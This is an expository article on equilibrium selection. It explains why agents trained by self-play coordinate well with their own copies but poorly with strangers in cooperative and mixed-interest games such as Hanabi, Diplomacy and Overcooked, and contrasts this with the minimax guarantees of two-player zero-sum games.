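# Equilibrium selection and the failure of pure self-play in general-sum and cooperative games

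## Equilibrium, self-play and the games used to test them

In self-play, a game-playing program trains by playing against copies of itself and adjusting its play according to the score. Programs trained this way have beaten the best human players at chess, Go and two-player poker, games in which one side wins what the other loses. In many other games, and in most dealings between people, at least some of the parties can gain together. A program trained by self-play on such a game can play very well with its own copies and badly with everyone else. The usual explanation starts from the fact that these games often have several stable ways of playing, each sound as long as everyone follows it. Game theorists call the question of which one the players reach, or should aim for, *equilibrium selection*.

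The board game Diplomacy, in which seven players each command a European power and compete for territory, is a clear example. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent named DORA entirely by self-play, without any human games to learn from. They began with a popular two-player variant, France against Austria, that keeps the original map, rules and victory condition. DORA decisively beat top human players at it. They then trained an agent by the same method for the full game. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested a version of that agent in games with six people, and it was mediocre. Seven players do make for more to learn, but the size of the game probably doesn't fully explain the result, because DORA succeeded in the two-player variant,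 which already has an astronomical number of possible moves.

### Strategies, payoffs and equilibria

A *strategy*, which machine-learning papers call a *policy*, gives a move, or a probability for each available move, in every situation a player might face. A *payoff* is the number a player tries to maximize, such as points, or 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. When chance is involved, the player tries to maximize the average payoff.

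Two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each keeps to the left or to the right. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass safely and each receives 1; otherwise each receives 0. *Convention for One* (2026), a philosophical essay, uses this game to present David Lewis's 1969 theory of convention.

| | Second driver keeps left | Second driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
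| **First driver keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A *best response* is the strategy that scores highest against a given set of opponents or partners. Against a driver who keeps left, it is to keep left. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone; in other words, everyone is playing a best response to everyone else. In symbols, write π for the whole set of strategies, π₋ᵢ for those of everyone except player *i*, and Vᵢ for player *i*'s average payoff. Then π is a Nash equilibrium if

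Vᵢ(π) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ)

for every player *i* and every alternative strategy πᵢ′.

Both drivers keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. In a third equilibrium, each driver tosses a coin. If the other driver is tossing a coin, either side of the road gives an average payoff of ½, so neither driver can do better by changing strategy alone, even though they collide half the time. An equilibrium therefore need not be a good outcome. Two strangers who have each learned *an* equilibrium strategy may also collide, since one may have learned left and the other right.

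How much this matters depends on the kind of game. In a *two-player zero-sum game*, such as chess, one player gains exactly what the other loses, and an equilibrium strategy is safe whatever the opponent does. In a *common-payoff game*, such as the driving game, all players receive the same score, so their interests do not conflict. In a *general-sum game*, the players' interests are not wholly opposed and need not be identical.

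*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small games to illustrate the difference between opposed and shared interests. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the worst case, expects 3 points, and gets 7 when its human opponent makes a mistake. In the common-payoff game, the agent aims for an outcome worth 8 to both players, but the human doesn't make the matching move and both get 1, the lowest possible score. The agent gains from an opponent's mistake, but a partner's mistake hurts both players, and hurts them more if the agent had relied on the partner to play correctly.

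### Training against oneself

In self-play, an agent starts with more or less random play and plays a game in which copies of it fill every seat. It uses the results to estimate which moves scored better than others in the situations that came up, and shifts its strategy a little towards those moves. The new version then plays itself, and this repeats a very large number of times. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) state the aim for two players as finding the pair of strategies π¹ and π² that maximises J(π¹, π²), the average score the two achieve together.

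In the driving game, suppose the loop starts with a random strategy that happens to keep left 51% of the time. Keeping left then matches the partner's choice 51% of the time and keeping right only 49%, so left scores slightly higher on average. The update might raise the share of left to 55%, which increases left's advantage. The process ends with an agent that always keeps left and always scores 1 with its copies. If the starting strategy had leaned right, the agent would always keep right and also score 1, so the score gives no reason to prefer either agent.

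DORA uses a similar but more complex training loop. One neural network proposes plausible moves for each player, and a second estimates how well each player is doing after a turn. On every turn, the program takes a short list of candidate moves for each player, computes an approximate Nash equilibrium for that turn alone, and plays it, though it occasionally picks a random move from the list to explore. It then trains both networks on the results. It also makes small changes to promising moves to look for better ones that the first network missed.

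Throughout this training, the agent plays only with itself, so its partner acquires every habit at the same moment it does. Its later trouble with strangers therefore need not be a sign of bad learning. Hu and colleagues observe that if self-play converges, it converges to a Nash equilibrium. The agent that always keeps left plays its part in one perfectly, but its training had no bearing on which side others keep to.

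### Conventions and how cross-play exposes them

Keeping left is a *convention*, one of several workable ways to coordinate, and is useful only if the others follow it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) distinguishes conventions from mere regularities, such as everybody eating and sleeping. Driving on the right in the United States is a convention because driving on the left would do just as well. A convention can arise without explicit agreement, as in David Hume's example, retold in the encyclopedia, of two men in a rowing boat who fall into a common stroke. In Lewis's account, conventions in the driving game correspond to the two equilibria in which drivers don't choose a side at random.

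Philosophers since Lewis have mostly assumed that a convention needs a group, so the word sounds odd when applied to an agent that has only played itself. *Convention for One* argues that a single person is enough. In one example, Kate has to take a pill during the night and cannot trust her memory, so she tips the medicine bottle over once she has taken it. She uses the bottle to tell her later self that she took the pill, and the reverse code would have worked equally well. A house guest who found the bottle on its side would learn nothing from it. The essay is not about machines, but an agent and its copies are in much the same position as Kate and her later self. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) applies Lewis's notion directly to self-play agents and treats the regularities they acquire in cooperative games as conventions in his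 sense.

*Cross-play* tests whether an agent depends on a private convention by pairing it with a partner from a separate training run. If run A produces the strategies (π¹ᴬ, π²ᴬ) and run B produces (π¹ᴮ, π²ᴮ), then A's self-play score is J(π¹ᴬ, π²ᴬ), and a cross-play score is J(π¹ᴬ, π²ᴮ). In the driving game, every run has a self-play score of 1. If half the runs learn left and half learn right, the average cross-play score is ½, the same as if each driver chose a side by tossing a coin. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the same example with robots that can avoid a collision by swerving to one side or by slowing down. Self-play teaches the robots to swerve, but each run settles on a side by chance, so robots from independent runs crash half the time.

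These robots lack what Hu and colleagues called *zero-shot coordination*, the ability to cooperate well with an unfamiliar partner at the first meeting, without prior agreement on how to play. In the test for it, as *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes it, the designers may agree in advance on a learning method, but each must then run it alone, and they may not even agree on the random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's chance choices.

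Cross-play is easy to run because it needs no human players. Hu and colleagues recommend it as a first filter, since a method whose separate runs cannot coordinate is unlikely to produce agents that coordinate with people. Success in cross-play does not show that agents will coordinate with people, because two runs of the same program share a design and a learning method and may well settle on the same habits, even ones that would baffle a person. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) raise the same concern in *The Convention Gap*, arguing that testing cooperative agents only with other machines may measure how well they work with machines rather than with people.

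### Hanabi

Much of the evidence comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players in which players see everyone's cards except their own. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a benchmark for AI research. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. Players hold five cards each, or four when there are four or five players. Together they try to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5.

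On each turn a player can give a *hint*, *discard* a card or *play* one. A player gives a hint by naming a colour or a rank and pointing out every matching card in another player's hand. This uses one of the team's eight information tokens, and discarding a card recovers one. A player who plays a card puts it on the table, possibly without knowing what it is. If it is the next card for its colour, it joins the stack. Otherwise the team loses the card and one of its three lives. Completing a stack also recovers a token. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when everyone has had one last turn after the deck runs out.

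The team scores a point for each card on the stacks, up to a maximum of 25. Bard and colleagues follow the published rules, under which a team that loses all three lives scores 0. Hu and colleagues instead let the team keep the points it had when it lost its last life. Fukushima and colleagues call these two systems strict and partial scoring, and anyone comparing averages from different papers has to check which one each paper uses.

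Hanabi is a good test because hints are scarce. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 in a game, too few to tell players both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards they need to play. Good players therefore read more into a hint than its literal content. Suppose a player holds a red 1 that could be played immediately, but her partner tells her only that the card is red. She can infer that her partner probably gave the hint because the card is playable, and play it. Another team might use a colour hint to mean that the player should keep the card. Either convention can work if both partners share it.

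### No-press Diplomacy

The Diplomacy board has 75 locations, of which 34 are *supply centres*. Each of the seven players starts with three or four centres and one unit for each. A player who controls a majority of the centres, 18, wins outright. Every turn, all players write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit may hold, move to a neighbouring location, help carry another unit across water, or *support* another unit's hold or move by adding to its strength. A lone attacker cannot dislodge a defender, so a player attacking an occupied location needs support from their own units or another player's.

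A support order has to match the order it supports exactly. If an Italian unit supports an Austrian move into one province but the Austrian unit moves into a different one, the support has no effect. In ordinary Diplomacy, the two players would settle this in conversation. The *no-press* version forbids all communication, so allies have to guess each other's orders from earlier moves. It may matter little which of two units attacks and which supports, just as it matters little which side of the road people drive on, but both players have to choose the same arrangement.

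Many games end in a draw, and the research discussed here then scores them by the *sum of squares*. If player *i* controls Cᵢ centres, that player's score is

Cᵢ² / (C₁² + C₂² + … + C₇²).

The seven scores add up to 1, so an agent no better or worse than its six opponents should average 1/7, or 14.3%, which serves as the benchmark. Squaring the centre counts favours the leaders. If a game ends with five survivors on 12, 8, 6, 4 and 4 centres, the leader gets 52% of the points with about a third of the centres, while the player with six gets 13%.

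Both Diplomacy papers describe the seven-player game as zero-sum because the total is fixed, but two players can still gain together at a third's expense. Suppose the two leaders in the example had first divided the third player's six centres equally. They would finish with 15 and 11 centres, and their scores would rise from 52% and 23% to 60% and 32%. Such joint gains are impossible in chess, a two-player zero-sum game, so Diplomacy belongs with the games of mixed interest.

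### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns both cooks the same 20 points, so this is another common-payoff game. The aim is to deliver as many soups as possible before time runs out. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it, such as by picking up or setting down an onion. Both cooks can see the full state of the game, and the rules are far simpler than Hanabi's.

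Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens to expose the difficulty of coordinating two cooks in a shared space. In Cramped Room, the cooks constantly get in each other's way. In Coordination Ring, they have to travel between opposite corners without blocking each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for some jobs than for others. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can reach everything needed to make a soup, so they have to pass items to each other. In Counter Circuit, the efficient but far from obvious method is to pass onions over the middle counter instead of carrying them around it.

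Carroll and colleagues describe how coordination can fail in such a kitchen. A soup is ready in one pot, and another pot still needs an onion. The human cook is better placed to fetch the onion, and the agent to deliver the soup. The agent expects the human to play perfectly, so it goes to get a dish. But the human has also noticed the soup and is already reaching for a dish, so neither of them is fetching the onion.

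## Why any equilibrium is safe in a two-player zero-sum game

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who has learned any equilibrium strategy can use it against a stranger and keep the same guaranteed minimum expected payoff, whatever the stranger has learned. The players can't be mismatched in the way that a driver who keeps left and one who keeps right are. The explanation begins with a theorem John von Neumann proved in 1928.

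### The minimax theorem

In *matching pennies*, two players each choose heads or tails. If the choices match, the first player wins 1 from the second; if they differ, she loses 1 to him. If she has to announce her choice in advance, he picks the other side and she loses 1. If he has to announce his, she matches it and wins 1. Choosing second is a large advantage when the players must announce a definite side, but the advantage disappears if they may announce a random strategy. If she announces that she will toss a fair coin, each player's average gain is zero whatever he does.

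Von Neumann showed that the same is true of every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves. Write u(x, y) for the first player's average payoff when she uses strategy x and he uses y, so that his payoff is −u(x, y). Each strategy of hers has a *floor*, the least she can get with it, and each strategy of his has a *ceiling*, the most he can be made to pay:

f(x) = min over y of u(x, y)

c(y) = max over x of u(x, y)

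No floor can be higher than any ceiling, since u(x, y) always lies between f(x) and c(y). The *minimax theorem* states that the highest floor and the lowest ceiling meet:

max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y) = v

The number v is the *value* of the game. According to lecture notes from Princeton University, it is the most a player can force an opponent who plays well to lose, even when the player knows the opponent's strategy. A strategy for chess or poker covers every situation that might come up, so the theorem also applies to games with many turns.

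At an equilibrium (x, y), the floor f(x) of her strategy equals the ceiling c(y) of his. He cannot push her payoff below u(x, y) by changing his strategy, so f(x) = u(x, y). She cannot raise it by changing hers, so c(y) = u(x, y). Since no floor is above any ceiling, x must have the highest floor and y the lowest ceiling, and both equal v. Playing x therefore earns her at least v against any opponent, including one who has studied her strategy.

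An equilibrium strategy is safe in the sense that it guarantees a player at least the value of the game on average, but that value may be negative. In Kuhn poker, a miniature poker game common in this research, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a unit per hand when both sides play optimally. An agent that plays an equilibrium strategy in both seats, and takes each seat half the time, cannot lose on average, because the values of the two seats, v and −v, cancel out.

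### Why equilibrium strategies are interchangeable

Suppose that one pair of players has settled on the equilibrium (x, y) and another pair on (x′, y′). If the first player of one pair meets the second player of the other, the payoffs are still the same. The proof is a chain of four inequalities that ends where it began:

u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′) ≥ u(x, y′) ≥ u(x, y)

- u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y), because x is her best response to y, so switching to x′ cannot help her.
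- u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′), because y′ is his best response to x′, and he wants her payoff to be as low as possible.
- u(x′, y′) ≥ u(x, y′), because x′ is her best response to y′.
- u(x, y′) ≥ u(x, y), because y is his best response to x.

A quantity cannot be larger than itself, so all four payoffs are equal. The pairs (x, y′) and (x′, y) are also equilibria. At (x, y′), for example, she can get at most u(x′, y′) against y′, and x already gives her that. He cannot push her payoff below u(x, y) against x, and y′ already holds her to that.

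The argument relies on the conflict of interest in the two steps where he tries to lower her payoff. In the driving game, both drivers want the same number to be high, so the chain of inequalities fails. If x and y are "left" and x′ and y′ are "right", the second inequality would require 0 ≥ 1.

### Matching pennies with a safe move

Matching pennies has many equilibria if each player has a third option, a safe move that makes the payoff 0 whatever the other player does. The table shows the first player's payoffs.

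| | He plays heads | He plays tails | He plays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **She plays heads** | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| **She plays tails** | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| **She plays safe** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose she plays heads with probability *a*, tails with probability *b*, and safe the rest of the time. She averages *a* − *b* if he plays heads, *b* − *a* if he plays tails, and 0 if he plays safe. If *a* and *b* differ, one of these averages is negative, and he can choose the move that produces it. If they are equal, all three are 0. Her equilibrium strategies are therefore exactly those with *a* = *b*. For example, she may toss a coin every time, play safe every time, or play safe half the time and toss a coin otherwise. The same goes for him.

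Every pairing of these strategies gives 0. If one training run produced an agent that always tosses a coin and another produced an agent that always plays safe, the two would behave differently, but their cross-play score would equal their self-play score, and neither would need any information about the other's strategy.

If he plays badly, choosing heads 70% of the time and tails 30%, her coin toss still earns 0 on average, because her gains from playing heads cancel her losses from playing tails. Her best response is to play heads every time, which earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per round. But an opponent who noticed this could switch to tails, and she would then lose 1 every round. *Best of Both* gives a more extreme example from rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium strategy of choosing at random wins nothing on average against an opponent who always plays rock. A player can win more by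 learning an opponent's weakness and exploiting it, but this requires leaving the equilibrium strategy, and the player may lose while learning.

In most games, equilibrium play gains more from an opponent's mistakes than it does in these. If he had a fourth move that gave her 1 unless she was playing safe, she would profit from her coin toss whenever he used that move. Chess and poker have many moves that lose something against sound play, so a program can beat people by a wide margin without having learned anything about them.

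### How self-play can find an equilibrium

A safe strategy is useful only if training can find one. The standard argument uses *regret*, the difference between what a player actually earned over a series of rounds and what the best single strategy, chosen with hindsight, would have earned against the same opposing play. If he plays heads 70 times in 100 rounds and tails 30 times, and she tosses a coin and breaks even, her regret is 40, because playing heads throughout would have earned her 40. Over T rounds with strategies x₁, …, x_T and y₁, …, y_T, the two players' regrets are

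R₁ = max over x of Σ u(x, yₜ) − Σ u(xₜ, yₜ)

R₂ = Σ u(xₜ, yₜ) − min over y of Σ u(xₜ, y)

where each sum runs over all the rounds. A *no-regret* learning method is one whose regret per round, R/T, shrinks towards zero as play goes on, however the opponent behaves. Such methods exist and can be simple. One of them keeps a weight for each move, multiplies the weight after every round by a factor that is larger the better the move would have done, and chooses moves in proportion to their weights.

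Suppose both players learn in this way. Let x̄ be her average strategy over the T rounds and ȳ his. Adding the two regrets cancels the payoffs they actually received, since whatever she won he lost. What remains is her best total in hindsight minus the lowest total he could have held her to. A fixed strategy of hers that meets y₁, …, y_T in turn earns, per round, what it would earn against the average ȳ, and the same holds for a fixed strategy of his. Dividing by T therefore gives

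(R₁ + R₂) / T = c(ȳ) − f(x̄)

The right-hand side is the gap between his ceiling and her floor. As regret per round goes to zero, the gap closes, and both average strategies approach equilibrium play. If each player's regret is 0.01 per round, x̄ guarantees her at least v − 0.02. *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* (2024) states the result in this form and credits it to a 1999 paper by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire. The same reasoning proves von Neumann's theorem. The highest floor and the lowest ceiling differ by no more than this gap, which can be made as small as one likes, so they must be equal. *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) derives a simple proof of the theorem from a learning method of this kind.

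The cancellation depends on the payoffs summing to zero, but it still holds approximately when the sum is close to zero. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) shows that if the two payoffs always add up to within δ of zero, the average strategies approach a point where neither player can gain more than 2δ by switching. MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) explains that in general-sum games as a whole, no-regret play leads only to a weaker condition called coarse correlated equilibrium.

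The guarantee applies to the players' average strategies, and their latest strategies may never settle. In ordinary matching pennies, if the player who wins on a match starts to favour heads, her opponent learns to favour tails. She then moves to tails, and he moves to heads. This cycle can continue indefinitely while their average strategies approach a fair coin toss.

It also leaves open how long training takes. The oldest method of this general type is *fictitious play*, in which each player always plays a best response to the other's record so far. It can have high regret against an arbitrary opponent, but Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that it works when both sides of a zero-sum game use it. According to *Optimism Without Regularization* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025), the rate that follows from her proof is very slow. With n moves per player, the gap after T rounds shrinks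 in proportion to 1/T^(1/n). At that rate, making the gap ten times smaller in a game with ten moves per player would take ten billion times as many rounds. Fictitious play is usually much faster than this in practice. In the paper's tests on games with 15 moves per player, total regret grew roughly with the square root of T, so a gap ten times smaller took about a hundred times as many rounds. A variant that counts the most recent round twice kept total regret roughly constant, and the paper proves this for games with two moves per player and a single equilibrium, in which both players randomise.

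The theorem applies less directly to a large trained agent than to any of these examples. The agent plays a tiny fraction of the possible games, estimates payoffs from samples, stores its strategy in a neural network that cannot represent every strategy exactly, and usually plays its latest strategy instead of an average. Its training may therefore stop well short of an equilibrium, leaving weaknesses that an opponent may find by looking for them. Unlike the two drivers, the agent can use any equilibrium strategy, and more training or a better method can bring it closer to one.

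### Which equilibrium a solver reaches

A zero-sum game whose payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range almost always has exactly one equilibrium, as Moon (2026) points out in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*. Games that people design tend to have whole-number payoffs and duplicated or equivalent options, so they can have more than one. *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (2026) observes that a zero-sum game with two equilibria has a continuum of them. If two strategies each guarantee a player the game's value v, so does any mixture of the two. Choosing which side of the road to drive on has no such continuum, since someone who keeps left three-quarters of the time isn't playing any equilibrium.

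A learning method may approach this set without converging to any point in it. In one of Moon's examples, one player wins 1 if the pennies match and nothing otherwise, but her opponent can instead pay her a flat ¼. His only equilibrium strategy is to pay the ¼. Hers is to play heads with any frequency between ¼ and ¾. Under fictitious play, he pays the flat amount as long as her record is inside that range, so she keeps playing whichever side does better against his past play. Eventually her record leaves the range. He then plays the side she has played less, which pays her only when she plays it too, and in time she switches to it. Moon proves that, if she starts without a prior record, her frequencies never converge, however she breaks ties. She therefore can't wait for her own strategy to settle before she stops learning, although every strategy in the range is equally safe.

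Other methods do converge, but to different equilibria. Leal (2026), in *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, ran six of them on six games small enough to work out all the equilibria beforehand. The six included CFR+, a regret-based method developed for poker, and R-NaD, the method behind DeepNash, which plays the board game Stratego at master level. R-NaD penalises departures from a *reference policy*, a strategy that it periodically resets to the current one. In a version of matching pennies where only one player has a safe move, R-NaD and CFR+ both used that move a third of the time, while fictitious play never used it. In lopsided games, R-NaD and CFR+ reached different equilibria. Leal also generated 180 such games at random, and both methods converged in 162 of them. In those 162, R-NaD always reached the equilibrium that spreads its choices most evenly, while CFR+ reached a less even one in 94%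 of them.

The two equilibria earn the same payoff against a best-responding opponent, as the interchangeability proof shows, and differ only against opponents who make mistakes. In Kuhn poker, Leal tested the R-NaD and CFR+ equilibria against opponents who folded or called too often, and R-NaD's did at least as well in all 25 cases. The largest difference was 0.018 per hand, which Leal calls small, though it is about a third of the game's value of 1/18. In two lopsided simultaneous-move games, the differences were below 0.01 and CFR+'s equilibrium did better against 17 of 25 opponents, so neither kind of equilibrium is better in general.

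If the reference policy helps decide where training ends, a designer might use it to choose the equilibrium. In *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, Leal (2026) set the reference to a chosen equilibrium before training as usual. Across five small games, training ended on average within 0.007 of the requested probability and very close to exact equilibrium. The endpoint depended on the reference and not on the starting strategy. In Kuhn poker, a run that started by bluffing with the worst card 5% of the time ended at 30% when the reference bluffed 30% of the time, and a run with those two values swapped ended at 5%.

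The control has limits. In the most lopsided game, a request for 0.32 ended near 0.19, which is an equilibrium but not the requested one. With the default step size, runs of the one-sided pennies game came close to equilibrium, but which equilibrium they approached varied with the random seed. This qualifies the earlier paper's claim that the equilibrium depends on the method and not the seed, because the solvers in that paper used no randomness. Both studies are by one independent researcher and use very small games and neural networks with fewer than 800 parameters, so they don't show how far a reference policy could steer an agent of DeepNash's size.

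The choice of equilibrium does not affect safety. Leal steered play in Kuhn poker to nine different bluffing rates and found that the worst result an opponent could inflict varied by less than 0.0002. But the first player earned more by bluffing more often against a fixed opponent who folded too often.

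## Why equilibria conflict in other games, and what decides between them

A poker program can use any equilibrium bluffing rate and be equally safe, but a driver who keeps left is safe only if other drivers keep left too. The interchangeability proof fails for driving because two of its steps hold only when one player's gain is the other's loss.

Outside two-player zero-sum games, each player has a separate payoff function, u₁ for her and u₂ for him. If (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria, the four best-response conditions become

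- u₁(x, y) ≥ u₁(x′, y)
- u₂(x′, y′) ≥ u₂(x′, y)
- u₁(x′, y′) ≥ u₁(x, y′)
- u₂(x, y) ≥ u₂(x, y′)

In a zero-sum game, u₂ = −u₁, so we can rewrite the two conditions on u₂ in terms of u₁, which reverses their inequalities. All four conditions then form a cycle. Without that substitution, they don't link. Each has an equilibrium pair on the left and a mismatched pair on the right, so they set an upper limit on the payoffs at a mismatched pair but no lower limit. At (x′, y), for instance, player 1 gets no more than at (x, y), and player 2 gets no more than at (x′, y′).

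She could instead choose the strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff. In the driving game, that is a coin toss, which gives her an average of ½ whatever he does, while keeping left guarantees only 0. This is safe, but it gives her only half of what two coordinated drivers get.

### The cost of a mismatch

Suppose a common-payoff game has k equally good conventions. Two players score 1 if they follow the same convention and 0 if they don't. If each training run settles on a convention at random, copies of an agent from a single run always score 1, but agents from different runs score 1/k on average. With ten conventions, this cross-play score is only 0.1. Hu and colleagues use a variation on this game, the lever game, to introduce their training method, Other-Play.

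Some conventions may emerge from training more often than others. If a run settles on convention *i* with probability pᵢ, agents from two independent runs agree with probability p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ², which is lowest when all the conventions are equally likely. With two conventions, one of which emerges in 90% of runs, the agents agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. A bias that doesn't affect the self-play score can therefore greatly improve the cross-play score.

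Players need many conventions in a game as complex as Hanabi, such as what a colour hint means and which card to discard when they know nothing about their hand. If two strangers each make five independent two-way choices at random, they agree on all five with probability (½)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%, and on two and a half on average. The harm depends on how much each disagreement affects the rest of the game. If each disagreement came up once in a game of Hanabi and lost the team a life, the team would have a one-half chance of losing three or more lives and scoring zero under strict scoring.

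A single planner controlling both players would not face this problem, because it could choose any of the best pairs of moves. Garrido-Merchán (2026) observes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that treating a common-payoff game as one agent's decision problem preserves the best attainable score but loses the information about which of several best joint moves each player will pick.

### Conflict over which equilibrium is better

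Neither driver minds which side they both keep to, but in the *battle of the sexes*, also known as Bach or Stravinsky, the players prefer different equilibria. Two friends want to go to a concert together. She prefers Bach and he prefers Stravinsky, and neither enjoys going alone.

| | He goes to Bach | He goes to Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **She goes to Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **She goes to Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

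Going to Bach together and going to Stravinsky together are both equilibria. If each goes to their own favourite, they end up at different concerts and get 0. In a third equilibrium, each goes to their own favourite with probability 3/5. She has no reason to change, because she averages 1.2 either way (3 × 2/5 from Bach, 2 × 3/5 from Stravinsky), and the same is true of him. But they meet only 48% of the time, and their average of 1.2 is less than the 2 each would get by always meeting at the other's favourite.

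If both could see the same coin toss, they could let it decide and average 2.5 each. Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, consider this the most reasonable answer in a symmetric game, since it gives the highest total and treats the players alike. In an asymmetric game, reasonable principles may conflict. Suppose Bach gives her 4 and him 1, while Stravinsky gives them 2 each. Bach has the higher total, 5 against 4. Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player, who gets 2 instead of 1. A fair coin toss maximises the product of their average payoffs, at 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, against 4 for either concert alone.

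Some equilibria cannot be justified by any such principle. Stastny and colleagues argue, for example, that no impartial measure of welfare would favour an equilibrium with payoffs of 1 and 11 over one with payoffs of 15 and 10. But players can still follow different defensible principles, which the researchers call *normative disagreement*. Two companies might separately train negotiating agents on different ideas of fairness, and the agents might then fail to reach a deal that both companies wanted. In the researchers' experiments, standard methods for training cooperative agents failed in games of this kind, and agents that could switch between principles cooperated significantly more. Switching did not remove the problem, because agents that cooperate with a wider range of partners are also easier to exploit.

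### Settling on a worse equilibrium

Players can also coordinate on an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another one. The standard example is the *stag hunt*, which goes back to a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters each choose to hunt either stag, which takes both of them, or hare, which one can catch alone.

| | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
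| **First hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

It is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. Let p be the probability that the other hunter hunts stag. Hunting stag then has an expected payoff of 4p, and hunting hare has an expected payoff of 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Stag is better only if 4p > 2 + p, which means p > 2/3.

Self-play that begins with random moves starts at p = ½. Hunting hare then scores 2.5 on average and hunting stag scores 2, so the update shifts the strategy towards hare. This lowers p, which makes stag even less attractive, until both copies always hunt hare and score 2. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) describes this in terms of *basins of attraction*, the sets of starting points from which learning ends at each equilibrium. In this game, the basin for hare contains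 every shared starting strategy with p below 2/3.

Cross-play does not reveal the failure. If every run ends at hare, agents from different runs score 2 when paired, just as copies of the same agent do, so a designer who didn't already know that 4 was possible would see nothing wrong.

Peysakhovich and Lerer trained pairs of agents on a stag hunt for 2,000 rounds, repeating each setting 100 times. Whether the agents ended up hunting together depended on the penalty for hunting alone and on how much each agent valued its partner's reward. If an agent gives weight α to its partner's payoff and 1 − α to its own, the threshold in the table above falls from 2/3 to (2 − 3α)/3. Any weight above 1/6 brings it below ½, so a run with two such agents that starts at random ends with both hunting stag. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that a large enough weight in just one agent is sufficient, which matters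 to a designer who controls only one of them. They also warn that in a more complex game such an agent may hurt itself for no benefit. The method doesn't help the two drivers, because they already want the same thing and still have to pick a side.

### Why a third player is enough

With three or more players, these problems return even when the payoffs always add up to the same total. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Anthony et al., 2020) studies a game called Matching, in which three players each choose one of two moves. If all three choose the same move, each gets 1/3. If one player differs from the other two, that player gets nothing and the others get 1/2 each.

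All three players choosing heads is an equilibrium, since a player who switched alone would drop from 1/3 to 0. But if two of them switch together, the third gets 0 while still playing the equilibrium strategy. The safest strategy is to toss a coin, which guarantees only 1/6 on average, because when the two opponents choose alike, the coin-tosser gets 1/3 half the time and nothing otherwise. The three players' guarantees in Matching therefore add up to only half of the total payoff, whereas the two players' guarantees in a two-player zero-sum game add up to all of it. How the other half is divided in Matching depends on which players team up.

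Ordinary learning methods are bad at forming alliances here. Hughes and colleagues fixed one player on a single choice and had the other two learn. The learners would have got the most, ½ each, by both choosing the opposite side. Unless they started there, they both ended up copying the fixed player and got 1/3 each. A learner who chooses the opposite side gets nothing unless the other does too, and copying never gets a learner less than choosing the opposite side would.

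Hughes and colleagues also generated 1,000 random symmetric three-player games in which each player has only two moves. In 54% of them, one player could adopt a fixed strategy that put the other two in a *social dilemma*, where both would gain by cooperating but greed or fear gives each a reason not to. The figure is not an estimate for larger games.

Seven-player Diplomacy has the same structure. Two players can gain by dividing a third's supply centres, but only if each chooses the other as an ally. Each player has six possible allies, so if everyone picked one at random, a player's choice would be returned one time in six. Allies must also match their orders and agree on how to divide the captured centres, and agreeing on the division is like choosing a concert. Leaving a border unguarded to help an ally can be a stag hunt, since it is worthwhile only if the ally is helping too. The two-player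 variant in which DORA beat top human players has no alliances.

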